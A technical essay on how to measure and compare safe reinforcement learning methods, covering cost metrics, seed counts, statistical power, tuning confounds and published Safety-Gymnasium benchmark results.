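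Evaluation at checkpoints only approximates what happened in training. Patel and Truong remove the randomness from the agents' actions during evaluation, but the agents act somewhat randomly while they learn. The peak costs from evaluation may therefore differ from the costs the agents incurred in training. Someone who cares about harm during training should add up the costs of the training episodes.

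"Violation rate" can also refer to either training or evaluation. Zhang and colleagues compute theirs over training. Patel and Truong define theirs over evaluation episodes, but seem to pool all the checkpoints. On one task, plain MAPPO, which ignores cost, had a violation rate of 76 per cent although its final policy averaged a cost of 806. If a quarter of that policy's episodes had stayed under the limit of 25, the rest would have needed an average cost above 1,000, more than one unit per step. Earlier checkpoints, when the robot was still slow, probably lowered the rate.

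### The longest unbroken violation

Total cost also doesn't record the order of events within an episode. Twenty unsafe steps give the same total whether they are scattered or consecutive, but scattered steps suggest that the robot briefly touches hazards, while consecutive steps suggest that it enters a hazard and stays there.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed a measure of this, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. For each episode, let Lᵢ be the length of the longest run of consecutive steps with a positive cost. Then

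EMCC = E[L], estimated as (1/N) × Σ Lᵢ.

In the example above, L is 1 if the twenty unsafe steps are all separate and 20 if they come in a row. Two methods that behaved in these ways throughout training would have the same cost rate but very different EMCCs. Eckel and colleagues intended the measure for safety during training. They objected that the usual limit on expected cost treats rare, severe events the same as frequent, mild ones.

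EMCC has a serious weakness, because a robot that drives straight through hazards can still score well if each crossing is quick. A robot that crosses ten hazards at ten steps each has a longest run of 10 and a total cost of 100, while one that stays at the edge of a single hazard for 15 steps has a longest run of 15 and a total cost of 15. EMCC ranks the first robot as safer, so it is useful only alongside total cost, and mainly where long exposure does extra damage, as with heat or radiation.

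EMCC does not seem to have caught on. The later papers on SB-TRPO, CRAX, Co2PO and the ADRC method all report other measures.

### Success that counts only when it is safe

None of the cost measures penalises an idle policy. The safe success rate does, because it counts an episode only if the agent completes the task without a violation:

safe success rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[task completed in episode i] × 1[no violation in episode i].

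The safe success rate is the share of episodes in which a policy completes the task without violating the constraint. It is zero for a policy that does nothing and for one that violates the constraint in every episode. *SafeDiSTL* reports this measure for teams of agents. Anyone using it has to state what counts as a violation. Policy A, for example, incurs some cost in every episode, but its total never exceeds 25. It has no violations if the limit is 25, but if any cost counts as a violation, its safe success rate is zero.

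Many tasks, including Point Goal and the speed-limit tasks, have no point at which the agent is finished. For such tasks Wagner and colleagues replace success with reward:

safe reward = (1/N) × Σ Rᵢ × 1[Cᵢ = 0].

Safe reward counts an unsafe episode as zero, however much the agent earned in it. This works as long as rewards are positive. On the Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, however, an agent can lose points by moving away from the goal, and counting an unsafe episode with a negative reward as zero improves the score. C-TRPO, for example, had an average reward of −2.5 on Point Goal but a safe reward of −2.2. Wagner and colleagues mark negative values separately and leave them out when they pick the best method.

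### What single scores hide

A single number that combines reward and cost can rank all the methods, but it doesn't show how a policy fails. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) adds a task cost, such as the distance to a target, to a penalty for breaking constraints. A total of 100 could then mean 90 for poor performance and 10 for constraint violations, or the reverse. The paper also reports a separate violation rate, which readers need to tell these cases apart.

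Another approach is to count the reward only if the policy meets the limit. Patel and Truong call this feasible return and define it as

feasible return = R̄ × 1[C̄ ≤ d],

where R̄ and C̄ are the policy's average reward and cost. The score cannot reward an agent for breaking the limit, but it jumps at the limit itself. On a velocity task in which six agents control one cheetah-like robot, MACPO finished with a reward of 1,159 and an average cost of 25.29. The limit was 25, so by this formula its score would be zero, the same as for plain MAPPO with its cost of 806. With a cost of 24.99 MACPO would have kept all 1,159 points. The standard deviation of its cost was 2.43, so which side of the limit it landed on was largely a matter of luck.

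In their results tables, Patel and Truong use the name for something else, namely the best reward at any checkpoint that met the limit:

best safe checkpoint = max over checkpoints t of R̂ₜ, among those with Ĉₜ ≤ d.

This measure gives MACPO 1,236 instead of zero, but it overrates unstable methods. MAPPO and HAPPO, another method that ignores cost, finished the four velocity tasks with average costs between 286 and 806. Both still scored between 698 and 1,362, presumably from checkpoints at which the robot had not yet learned to run fast. On one of these tasks HAPPO scored 1,362 and MACPO only 663, so a reader who saw only this column would choose HAPPO. But HAPPO finished with a cost of 532, speeding for half the episode, while MACPO finished with a cost of 0.5.

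Scoring methods by their best safe checkpoint also inflates the scores of those that stay safe throughout training. MAPPO-Lagrangian finished one of the ant tasks with a reward of 1,038, but its best safe checkpoint had a reward of 1,315. Part of the difference may be a real decline late in training, and part may be luck, since the highest of many noisy measurements is usually above the true value.

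Engineers often deploy an earlier checkpoint, and there is nothing wrong with that. The checkpoint's score is fair if the researcher fixes the selection rule in advance and then measures the chosen checkpoint's reward and cost again on new episodes. Publishing the final policy's scores as well shows whether the method would have stayed safe without that selection.

Reward and cost can also be reported separately. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first checks which methods meet the cost limit, then compares reward among those that do. Each method still either passes or fails, but readers can see how far it is from the limit and how much reward it earned.

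### Matching measures to questions

Excessive caution has to be measured separately, because every measure of danger improves as an agent becomes more timid. One option is to measure the unused budget, d − C̄. In Tomilin and colleagues' runs, SACLag, a Lagrangian version of SAC, ended with costs of 5.4 on Point Goal and 0.4 on the ant's speed-limit task, against a limit of 25. PPO-Lag used most of its budget on both tasks and earned more reward. Unused budget alone does not prove timidity, since a skilled agent may avoid hazards without losing reward, but it is a warning sign when another method earns more reward within the same limit.

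Counting how often each method earns the highest safe reward shows the same problem across a whole suite. PPO-Lag was safe on 96 per cent of CRAX's 24 combinations of task and difficulty level, more than any other method, but came first on only two. P3O was safe on just 71 per cent and came first on eight.

| Question | Measures to report | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm does training cause? | Total training cost, peak cost, cumulative violation | Safe periods that cancel unsafe ones, and agents that never learn to move |
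| Is the finished policy safe to deploy? | Mean cost, violation probability, depth of violation and safe success rate, all on new episodes | Checkpoints chosen after the fact |
| How bad are rare disasters? | Worst-5% mean, depth of violation, longest unbroken violation | Too few episodes, and quick crossings that keep each violation short |
| Is the policy too cautious? | Reward and unused budget together, safe success rate | Tasks on which the constraint does not bind |

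## Telling a real difference between methods from noise

Suppose one safe method earns 60 points on a task and another earns 55, both within the cost limit. The gap may reflect how they handle danger, but it may also have other causes. Training the same method with a new seed produces a different policy, and evaluating the same policy on new episodes produces a different score. The score also depends on the method's settings and implementation. Running more seeds averages out differences between training runs, and running more episodes averages out differences between episodes. Neither removes the effect of settings or implementation, because every run of the method shares them.

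### Variation between training runs

Tomilin and colleagues measured how much seeds affect results on CRAX by training eight methods with 20 seeds on the easiest level of all eight tasks. For each method, they computed a 95 per cent confidence interval around the mean final score. If they repeated the experiment many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true mean. They report the interval's half-width, the distance from the mean to either end, as a percentage of the mean.

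Averaged over tasks, methods and both reward and cost, the half-width was about 90 per cent with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five, and it shrank slowly after that. With ten seeds it was about 5 per cent on Point Goal and Point Circle, but around 30 per cent on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. On the hardest tasks it was still near 30 per cent with 20 seeds, because occasionally a run never learned a useful policy. Percentages of the mean exaggerate the noise when the mean is close to zero. For example, FOCOPS averaged 0.4 points on Spider Lift, so an error of 0.2 points counts as 50 per cent.

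The usual formula for the half-width, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, is

half-width = t × s / √n,

where n is the number of seeds, s is the standard deviation of their scores, and t is a multiplier that allows for the fact that s is itself an estimate. The multiplier is 12.7 for two seeds, 4.3 for three and 2.3 for ten. If s is 20 per cent of the mean, the half-width is 4.3 × 20 / 1.73, or about 50 per cent, with three seeds and about 14 per cent with ten.

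The formula for the interval uses only the spread among the runs the experimenter completed. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, Tomilin and colleagues found a narrower interval with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs agreed by chance. A reader who saw only the three-seed result could not have told that the agreement was chance.

A few seeds are especially likely to give a misleadingly narrow interval when a method sometimes fails outright. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 tasks without safety constraints. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30 per cent of the PPO runs failed. At that rate, three seeds all succeed 34 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and the experimenter then sees three similar high scores and a narrow interval. Ten seeds all succeed only 3 per cent of the time.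 The formula for the interval also assumes that scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Only about 32 per cent of the score distributions in the study showed no significant departure from normal, and some had two separate peaks.

Tanaka and Mahmood also point out that a confidence interval does not describe how much runs vary, because it shrinks towards zero width with more seeds while the spread of the runs stays the same. Someone who will train a robot's policy once and deploy it needs to know that spread. Tanaka and Mahmood suggest measuring it by the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the runs.

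Averaging can also hide failed runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends the interquartile mean, which pools the runs from all tasks, drops the top and bottom quarters and averages the rest. It is less noisy than the median, and a single outlier cannot dominate it. But if a method fails badly in a fifth of its runs, the interquartile mean can leave out every failure, so it is a poor choice for costs. *JAXOLOTL* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026), a benchmark suite in which one policy must follow many different instructions, kept the plain mean so that poor results on hard tasks would count.

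### How many seeds a comparison needs

With few seeds, even identical methods can look different. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained the algorithm TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with the same settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves were far apart, and a statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there is no real difference. This p-value is probably too small, because the test used whole learning curves, and neighbouring points on a curve are not independent. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared only final scores, with five seeds per algorithm, and found a significant difference (p = 0.031) between two algorithms that in fact performed equally well on HalfCheetah. At the usual threshold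 of 0.05, one in twenty comparisons between equally good algorithms will show a significant difference.

The opposite error is to miss a real difference. A power calculation estimates how many seeds are needed to avoid it. For two methods with the same standard deviation σ between seeds and a true gap Δ, the number of seeds per method is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ / Δ)².

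The 1.96 corresponds to the 0.05 threshold, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap. Suppose the true gap is 7 per cent of the mean, about the gain reported for Co2PO on three seeds. If σ is 20 per cent of the mean, the comparison needs about 128 seeds per method. If σ is 5 per cent, it needs about 8, or a couple more to allow for estimating σ from so few runs.

Halving the gap between two methods quadruples the number of seeds needed to detect it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes 99. If the standard deviation is unknown, a pilot can estimate it. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests using about ten seeds for the pilot and deciding on the smallest improvement that would matter.

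A study with too few seeds also exaggerates the differences it finds. With three seeds per method and σ at 20 per cent, the measured gap must be around 45 per cent to be significant. A true gap of 7 per cent can therefore reach significance only if the study measures it at more than six times its real size.

Studies that ran very many seeds support these estimates. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then drew smaller samples from the results. Reliable median scores took closer to 50 to 100 runs, more than the three to ten typically used in published comparisons and the 20 or 30 that many researchers thought would be plenty. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small classic tasks. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds per task, unless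 one algorithm was clearly ahead on every task.

The two papers disagree about how many runs the bootstrap needs. The bootstrap computes intervals without assuming a normal distribution, by drawing many new samples from the observed runs, with replacement, and measuring how much the average varies between them. Agarwal and colleagues found that it worked well with as few as ten runs per game, while Jordan and colleagues warn against relying on it with fewer than 100. They differ probably partly because Jordan and colleagues wanted the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at once. That depends on the extreme ends of the resampled averages, which a small sample captures poorly.

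Jordan and colleagues conclude that rigorous benchmarking often takes too much computation to be the main evidence for a method, but this depends on the simulator. A full PPO run on Reacher Reach takes 13 minutes in CRAX on one graphics processor, so running two methods of similar speed with 128 seeds each would take a little over two days. On a slower simulator, it may be better to switch to a task that separates the methods more widely. If the true gap is twice the standard deviation, the formula gives four seeds per method, or about six after allowing for the small sample.

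### Evaluation episodes and rare failures

Even after training has finished, a policy's measured cost depends on which episodes the experimenter runs. Policy B from the earlier example meets the limit of 25 with a true average of 20, but its cost in any one episode is either 0 or 400, with a standard deviation of about 87. Over 128 episodes, as in CRAX, the average has a standard error of 87 / √128, or about 7.7. Roughly one evaluation in five would put Policy B over the limit, while Policy A, with a cost of 20 in every episode, would always pass.

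Running more episodes takes little compute and solves this problem, but it does not replace training more policies. Running ten policies for 128 episodes each produces 1,280 episodes, but only ten independent pieces of evidence about the training method. Jackermeier and colleagues therefore compute their intervals over separately trained policies, even though each policy attempts many tasks.

Rare failures need a different calculation, because a policy that has not failed yet gives no spread to measure. If a policy fails with probability p in each episode, the chance of seeing no failure in N independent episodes is (1 − p)^N. That chance is at least 5 per cent as long as p is no more than about 3 / N, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 128 episodes without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent (3 / 128). At that rate, a robot that runs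 1,000 episodes a day would fail about 23 times a day. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure.

The same reasoning applies to seeds. If ten training runs produce no bad policy, about a quarter of all runs could still produce one. The rule of three gives 30 per cent, which is slightly too high for so few runs. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports this kind of interval for the proportion of newly trained agents that usually reach a later phase of their task. When none of 50 seeds did so, the interval still ran from 0 to 7.1 per cent. The paper's formula is slightly more cautious than the rule of three, which would give an upper limit of 6 per cent.

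Both calculations assume that the test episodes resemble those the policy will face later. Completing every test episode without a safety violation on one kind of layout is only weak evidence that the policy will be safe on another.

### Tuning and implementation

In Tomilin and colleagues' standard results, FOCOPS is well ahead on the easiest level of Point Push. It earned 64 points, compared with 27 for PPO-Lag and 17 for PPO-PID, which adds Stooke and colleagues' damping terms. P3O earned 48 but slightly exceeded the limit. A reader would naturally conclude that FOCOPS handles the constraint better.

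A tuning experiment gave very different results. PPO-Lag, PPO-PID and P3O all build on PPO, which has a setting called the clip that limits how far one round of learning can usefully change the probability of an action. Tomilin and colleagues had taken their default of 0.3 from software tuned for locomotion without constraints. In shorter runs with three seeds, lowering the clip to 0.1 changed the results as follows.

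| Method | Reward, clip 0.3 | Reward, clip 0.1 | Cost, clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 25.3 | 81.2 | 24.9 |
| PPO-PID | 31.4 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 82.1 | 25.9 |
| FOCOPS (has no clip) | 50.3 | – | – |

All three methods overtook FOCOPS, whose best result in the tuning experiments, from longer runs, was 71.2. Three seeds are few, particularly on Point Push, but the improvement of about 50 points is far larger than the usual seed noise. The clip setting has nothing to do with safety. With the better setting, the three methods were less than one point apart, although they set the penalty on cost in different ways. Much of the original ranking on this task therefore reflected how well PPO was tuned.

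The same experiment shows why using the same configuration for every method isn't automatically fair. The entropy coefficient controls how strongly training encourages varied actions. Raising it from 0.005 to 0.02 lifted the three PPO-based methods to between 70 and 75 points but reduced FOCOPS from 50 to 29. Costs hardly changed in most of these runs, so comparing only final costs would not have revealed the effect.

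A fair comparison gives each method the same number of tuning runs, then trains the chosen setting again on new seeds. Otherwise, luck inflates the winner's score. If five settings are equally good, the standard deviation between seeds is 20 per cent and each setting gets three seeds, the best-scoring one will, on average, look about 13 per cent better than it really is. Even without selection, repeated results can differ noticeably. FOCOPS with its default settings earned 52.8 points on Point Push in a three-seed experiment and 64.3 in the main ten-seed one, although training was equally long in both.

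Two implementations of the same algorithm can differ just as much. Ji and colleagues compared their own library, SafePO, with older code on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks. On the easier Point Goal task, PPO-Lag's cost was 1.50 times the limit in SafePO but 0.77 times the limit in an older OpenAI library. A Lagrangian version of TRPO beat PPO-Lag on both reward and cost in SafePO but was slightly behind on both in the OpenAI library. The implementations differed even more for FOCOPS on a task where a car-like robot presses buttons. The original code earned 53 per cent of unconstrained PPO's reward at six times the cost limit, while the SafePO version earned 4 per cent at 1.2 times the limit. Ji and colleagues used only a handful of seeds, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

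Problems of this kind also occur outside safety research. Henderson and colleagues ran three implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with networks of the same size and got average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205.

### Scoring a task's discriminative power

The tools above can be combined into a score for the task itself. The first step is to choose several methods that handle constraints differently, tune them equally and train each with the same number of seeds. It is best to leave out the unconstrained reference, because it ignores cost and would differ from every safety method. In a group of eight methods, including it would make 7 of the 28 pairs look separated even if all the safety methods tied.

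The next step is to compute a confidence interval for the difference between each pair. Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different spreads. Its standard error is √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂). Checking whether the methods' separate intervals overlap is not a substitute, because two such intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. The pairwise score is then

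pairwise score = pairs whose difference interval excludes zero / all pairs.

Testing many pairs of methods produces false alarms. With eight equally good methods, about 1.4 of the 28 pairs would appear to differ at the 0.05 threshold, on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of pairs, which lowers it here to 0.0018. This strict threshold roughly doubles the number of seeds needed for the same power. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also mentions false-discovery-rate control, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences and misses fewer real differences than Bonferroni does.

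For example, five methods might have mean rewards of 60, 58, 52, 44 and 30, with ten seeds each and a standard deviation of 5. After the Bonferroni correction for ten pairs, a difference has to exceed about 7.1 points. Eight of the ten pairs exceed this, so the score is 80 per cent. If the standard deviation were 20, only the difference between the methods with rewards of 60 and 30 would be large enough, and the score would be 10 per cent.

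A low score can therefore mean either that the methods perform about equally well or that there are too few seeds. To tell which, the researcher can decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, say 3 points. If the whole interval lies between −3 and 3, the methods are equivalent for practical purposes. If the interval includes zero but also differences larger than 3 points, the comparison is undecided and needs more seeds. If most pairs of methods are equivalent on a task, the task itself fails to separate them. The threshold also guards against the opposite problem, which Agarwal and colleagues raise, that with enough data even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

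The second score checks whether the ranking would survive a repeat of the experiment. The researcher randomly divides each method's seeds into two halves, ranks the methods separately in each half and computes

rank agreement = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

This number, known as Kendall's tau, is 1 for identical rankings and averages about 0 for unrelated ones. If two rankings of five methods agree on the order of eight pairs and disagree on two, it is 0.6. Averaging over many random splits keeps the result from depending on any one split. Each ranking uses only half the seeds, so the result somewhat understates how stable the full ranking is.

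The researcher should compute both scores for reward among the methods that meet the cost limit, and again for a measure such as violation probability. Both scores can be high because of the settings or implementation rather than the methods themselves. With the default clip, for example, Point Push would probably separate FOCOPS from PPO-Lag and PPO-PID in every half of the seeds, although their order reversed in the tuning experiment. Repeating the scoring with a second set of tuned settings, or a second implementation, would reveal this problem.

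### Item discrimination

Test theory, the statistical study of exams, uses a measure called item discrimination for a similar purpose. It is the correlation between people's scores on one question and their total scores on the others. It is high when people who do well on the rest of the exam tend to answer that question correctly. A question that everyone gets right, or everyone gets wrong, cannot discriminate between people because their scores on it don't vary. In a benchmark, the tasks correspond to the questions and the methods correspond to the people.

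A safety benchmark often compares fewer than ten methods, whereas an exam may have thousands of candidates. If the correlation across eight methods is 0.6, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.9, so the task could be excellent or useless at telling methods apart. With 50 methods, the interval would run from about 0.4 to 0.75. Reaching 50 by adding variants of PPO-Lag would not help much, because their scores would rise and fall together.

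Item discrimination also assumes that all the tasks test roughly the same ability. In CRAX, FOCOPS does best on navigation and worst on several tasks that involve moving forward on legs. A legged task could separate the methods clearly and still have low or negative item discrimination because it ranks them differently from the other tasks. Removing it would make the benchmark more consistent but hide a real weakness of FOCOPS. With so few methods, the pairwise and rank-agreement scores are safer guides, and negative item discrimination is mainly a reason to look at what the task requires.

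## What published results show for single-agent suites

Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, noted that earlier work on safe reinforcement learning had mostly used Point Goal, the easiest environment in Safety Gym, and that some papers had used even simpler versions of it. Their own experiments covered six navigation tasks, but they removed the moving obstacles from the car's Button task and the pillar from its Push task to make training easier.

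The broadest set of results comes from Ji and colleagues, who ran eight constrained methods on 46 single-agent tasks in Safety-Gymnasium with a cost limit of 25. Four of the methods, PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag, PPO-PID and RCPO, penalize cost with an adjustable weight. The other four, CPO, PCPO, CUP and FOCOPS, build the limit into each policy update. The table shows how many of these results met the limit on the velocity tasks and on the easier navigation tasks (level 1). Each navigation task comes in five versions, one per robot.

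| Task family | Results within the limit | Cost of unconstrained PPO | Best reward within the limit, as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | 44 of 48 | 171 to 960 | 48% to 91% |
| Circle | 8 of 40 | 203 to 829 | 60% to 86% |
| Goal | 25 of 40 | 45 to 106 | 29% to 119% |
| Push | 27 of 40 | 33 to 181 | 33% to 530% |
| Button | 13 of 40 | 111 to 399 | 0% to 10% |

PPO exceeded the limit on every task counted here, so the constraint appears to bind in every family. Only the velocity tasks look easy when judged by average cost.

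The Safety-Gymnasium results don't include standard deviations, so readers can't tell which differences exceed the noise. The OmniSafe results of Ji and colleagues include standard deviations for the velocity tasks and for some Goal and Button tasks. However, these results aren't an independent check, because the two papers share most of their authors and some figures are identical. For example, PPO's average cost on the harder Point Goal task is 159.28 in both. OmniSafe's standard deviations also combine differences between seeds with differences between evaluation runs, so they are only a rough guide to the noise.

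### Speed-limited locomotion

Ji and colleagues wrote that all constrained methods met the cost limit on the velocity tasks and that their rewards hardly differed. However, four of their own results exceeded the limit. Three exceeded it slightly, with costs between 25 and 33, but TRPO-Lag on the humanoid had a cost of 60. In OmniSafe, the same combination again had a cost of 60, with a standard deviation of 117. Costs cannot be negative, so a spread that wide probably means that most runs were safe and a few were very unsafe.

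On some robots, the best methods earn nearly the same reward. In OmniSafe's results for Hopper, CUP earned 1,716 points, CPO 1,714 and PPO-PID 1,713, with standard deviations between 6 and 18. In the Safety-Gymnasium results, they earned 1,716, 1,713 and 1,709. The three methods handle the constraint in quite different ways, but all have probably reached about the highest reward that the speed limit allows, so a better method could score only slightly higher.

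Scores on HalfCheetah are less tightly clustered. PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag, CUP and CPO scored between 2,786 and 2,946 in OmniSafe, a range smaller than the standard deviation of three of the four. PCPO scored only 1,678. On Ant, PCPO also scored about 1,000 points less than PPO-Lag, a gap of more than ten times either method's standard deviation. Results on the velocity tasks can therefore show that a method is weak, but they separate the better methods poorly.

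On the two-legged Walker, the methods differ in how consistent their runs are. TRPO-Lag earned 3,207 points with a standard deviation of only 8, while CPO earned 2,075 with a standard deviation of 962. CUP's standard deviation was 1,114. TRPO-Lag's scores were nearly the same in every run while CPO's varied widely, which distinguishes the two methods even though the gap between their averages is only slightly larger than CPO's standard deviation and could be dismissed as noise.

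Hoang and colleagues also tested velocity tasks and found that all the algorithms learned well, which they attributed to the absence of obstacles and random elements. The generous cost limit of 25 is probably another reason. Wagner and colleagues estimate that methods must incur a cost of around 17 to make progress on the hardest navigation tasks, but well below 1 on velocity tasks, so the same limit leaves much more slack on velocity tasks.

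When Wagner and colleagues set the limit to zero, the velocity tasks separated the methods much more clearly. On Hopper, CPO and their own method, SB-TRPO, both avoided speeding in essentially every episode and earned 880 and 860 points respectively, a difference far smaller than the noise. C-TRPO, a variant of CPO that reshapes the trust region to keep out unsafe policies, was just as safe but earned only 4 points. TRPO-Lag was safe in 60 per cent of episodes. On Swimmer, P3O had a safe reward of 94 and was safe in 88 per cent of episodes, while SB-TRPO had a safe reward of 48 and was safe in 98 per cent. CPO was safe 99 per cent of the time but moved slightly backwards. The robots and the reward were the same as before, so much of the saturation on these tasks comes from the limit and the use of average cost.

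### Circle

In the Circle tasks, a robot earns reward for moving quickly around a large circle but incurs a cost for crossing a boundary that cuts across it. The best safe path follows the boundary for part of the way. Hoang and colleagues considered these tasks easier than the rest of Safety Gym because the constraint is not random. The boundary never moves, so an agent can learn one safe route and repeat it.

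The published scores do not show that Circle is too easy at a limit of 25. Across both levels and all five robots, only 23 of the 80 results in Safety-Gymnasium met the limit. At level 1, five of the 32 failures exceeded the limit by less than 3 units, which could easily be noise, but many exceeded it by much more. With the car, TRPO-Lag, RCPO and CPO all had costs between 69 and 78. Unconstrained PPO had a cost of 209, so these methods had still learned a good deal about the boundary.

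At the harder level 2, 15 of the 40 results met the limit, compared with 8 at level 1, even though PPO, which ignores the cost, generally had higher costs at level 2. Whether a method meets the limit therefore depends on more than how dangerous the task is for an agent that ignores the cost.

The rewards are harder to interpret. On the easier Point Circle task, PPO-Lag, CUP and FOCOPS earned between 45 and 47 points, while TRPO-Lag, RCPO, CPO and PPO-PID earned between 91 and 94. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But unconstrained PPO earned only 55, and adding a constraint cannot raise the best attainable reward, so some other part of training must account for most of the gap.

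The underlying learning algorithm could explain only part of the result. TRPO-Lag and CPO build on TRPO, but PPO-PID, which is also in the higher group, builds on PPO. PPO-PID and PPO-Lag differ mainly in how they set the penalty weight on constraint violations, which should not double the reward. The researchers may also have set up the runs differently. Training unconstrained TRPO on the same task and rerunning PPO-Lag and PPO-PID side by side would help settle the question. Until then, the scores on Point Circle separate the methods without showing which handles the boundary better.

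### Goal, Push and Button

Navigation tasks rearrange the hazards in every episode, so the robot has to use its sensors. Ji and colleagues found that performance oscillated much more on these tasks than on the velocity tasks, and that methods differed more visibly.

On the easier Car Goal task, CPO scored 26 points with a cost of 41, while TRPO-Lag scored 27 points with a cost of 27, a third lower than CPO's and just over the limit. The OmniSafe runs had almost the same costs, 43 for CPO and 27 for TRPO-Lag, with standard deviations of 14 and 6. Ray and colleagues had also found that CPO consistently exceeded the limit on the original Safety Gym. This overshoot comes from the way CPO handles the constraint.

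Rewards also vary among methods that meet the limit. On the easier Goal task with a racing car, TRPO-Lag earned 13.4 points at a cost of 19, while PPO-Lag earned 2.9 points at a cost of 13. The differences are less clear on Point Goal, the task that most early papers relied on. In OmniSafe, TRPO-Lag and PCPO both earned about 18.5 points within the limit, and CUP earned 14.4. That difference of about 4 points is smaller than CUP's standard deviation of 6.7, so Point Goal is a poor task for ranking these three methods.

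Point Goal does reveal excessive caution in one method that doesn't show up on velocity tasks. The PPO version of Sauté, which adds the remaining safety budget to what the agent observes, earned 91 per cent of PPO-Lag's reward on the ant's velocity task and 97 per cent on the humanoid's. On Point Goal it earned only 2.0 points at a cost of 8, while TRPO-Lag earned 18.5 at a cost of 23. The gap in reward is more than four times the larger standard deviation, though better tuning of Sauté's penalty might narrow it.

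The harder level of Point Goal is so difficult that none of the constrained methods considered here both stayed within the cost limit on average and earned a substantial reward. In OmniSafe, all eight main constrained methods exceeded the limit on average. TRPO-Lag came closest to meeting it, with a cost of 26.0, and earned 4.6 points, compared with about 25 for unconstrained PPO. Sauté met the limit with a cost of 22 but lost 1.9 points.

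For many robots, Push looks easier when judged only by violations because the agent never learned to push the box. With the ant, all eight methods had costs below 1, and none earned more than 0.15 points. Even PPO, which has no constraint, earned only 0.46. Across the five robots, PPO earned at most 1.1 points on the easier Push task, compared with 11 to 82 on the easier Goal task. On Point Push, RCPO earned 4.4 points while staying within the limit, over five times PPO's 0.8. PPO was evidently badly trained here, so these scores mostly reflect how well each method learned to push.

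Button is different because PPO learned the task well. The robot has to reach the highlighted button while avoiding the wrong buttons, hazard zones and moving obstacles. At level 1, PPO earned between 8 and 39 points, but no method that met the cost limit earned more than about a tenth of PPO's reward on the same robot. At level 2, the best method within the limit earned 17 per cent of PPO's reward. Many of the low costs on Button come from robots that barely attempt the task.

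Longer training may raise some of these low scores. Hoang and colleagues trained PPO-Lag on their simplified Car Button task with a limit of 28. It earned 5.3 points after 10 million steps, 8.9 after 20 million and 14.4 after 30 million. In the Safety-Gymnasium results, PPO-Lag had earned 0.1 on the full version. Hoang and colleagues also used larger networks, so training time is only one of several possible reasons for the difference.

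Their own method, SIM, starts from a policy of this kind. It collects episodes, labels those with high reward and acceptable cost as good and those with low reward or excessive cost as bad, and trains the policy to imitate the good ones and avoid the bad ones. With a cost limit of 18 and six seeds, SIM earned the highest reward of the safe methods on all six navigation tasks, including both Button tasks. SIM had an advantage because PPO-Lag had already trained its initial policy, but the result suggests that the Button tasks can tell methods apart after enough training.

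### The harder tasks at a zero limit

Wagner and colleagues ran the most demanding comparison. They trained SB-TRPO and ten existing methods for 20 million steps on level-2 tasks, with five seeds each, and set the cost limit of the existing methods to zero.

SB-TRPO modifies CPO, whose recovery step reduces cost as much as the trust region allows. SB-TRPO always requires only a fixed share of that reduction, 75 per cent in the main experiments, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. This can help, for example, when a robot can earn reward only by entering a room where one of its two possible actions is dangerous. CPO can lower the expected cost both by making the robot choose the dangerous action less often and by making it enter the room less often. As long as there is any chance of the dangerous action, entering more often would raise the cost, so CPO never reverses the drop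 in visits. The resulting policy is safe but earns less reward than it could. With SB-TRPO's weaker requirement, the policy can learn to act safely inside the room and keep entering it.

The table gives the safe reward, which counts any episode with a violation as zero, on the Circle and navigation tasks. The share of episodes without any cost is in brackets.

| Method | Car Circle | Point Push | Car Push | Point Goal | Car Goal |
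|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 (99%) | 0.33 (79%) | 0.38 (71%) | 1.6 (68%) | 1.4 (66%) |
| PPO-Lag | 7.5 (86%) | −0.29 (59%) | −0.13 (65%) | 1.3 (47%) | 1.2 (45%) |
| TRPO-Lag | 11 (81%) | −0.49 (78%) | −0.19 (89%) | 0.09 (79%) | 0.23 (75%) |
| PPO-PID | 0.96 (91%) | −2.7 (79%) | −0.71 (72%) | −1.8 (81%) | −0.59 (69%) |
| RCPO | 10 (90%) | −0.48 (84%) | −0.48 (81%) | −0.01 (85%) | 0.21 (77%) |
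| CPO | 0.96 (99%) | −1.2 (77%) | −1.3 (93%) | −1.3 (86%) | −0.73 (82%) |
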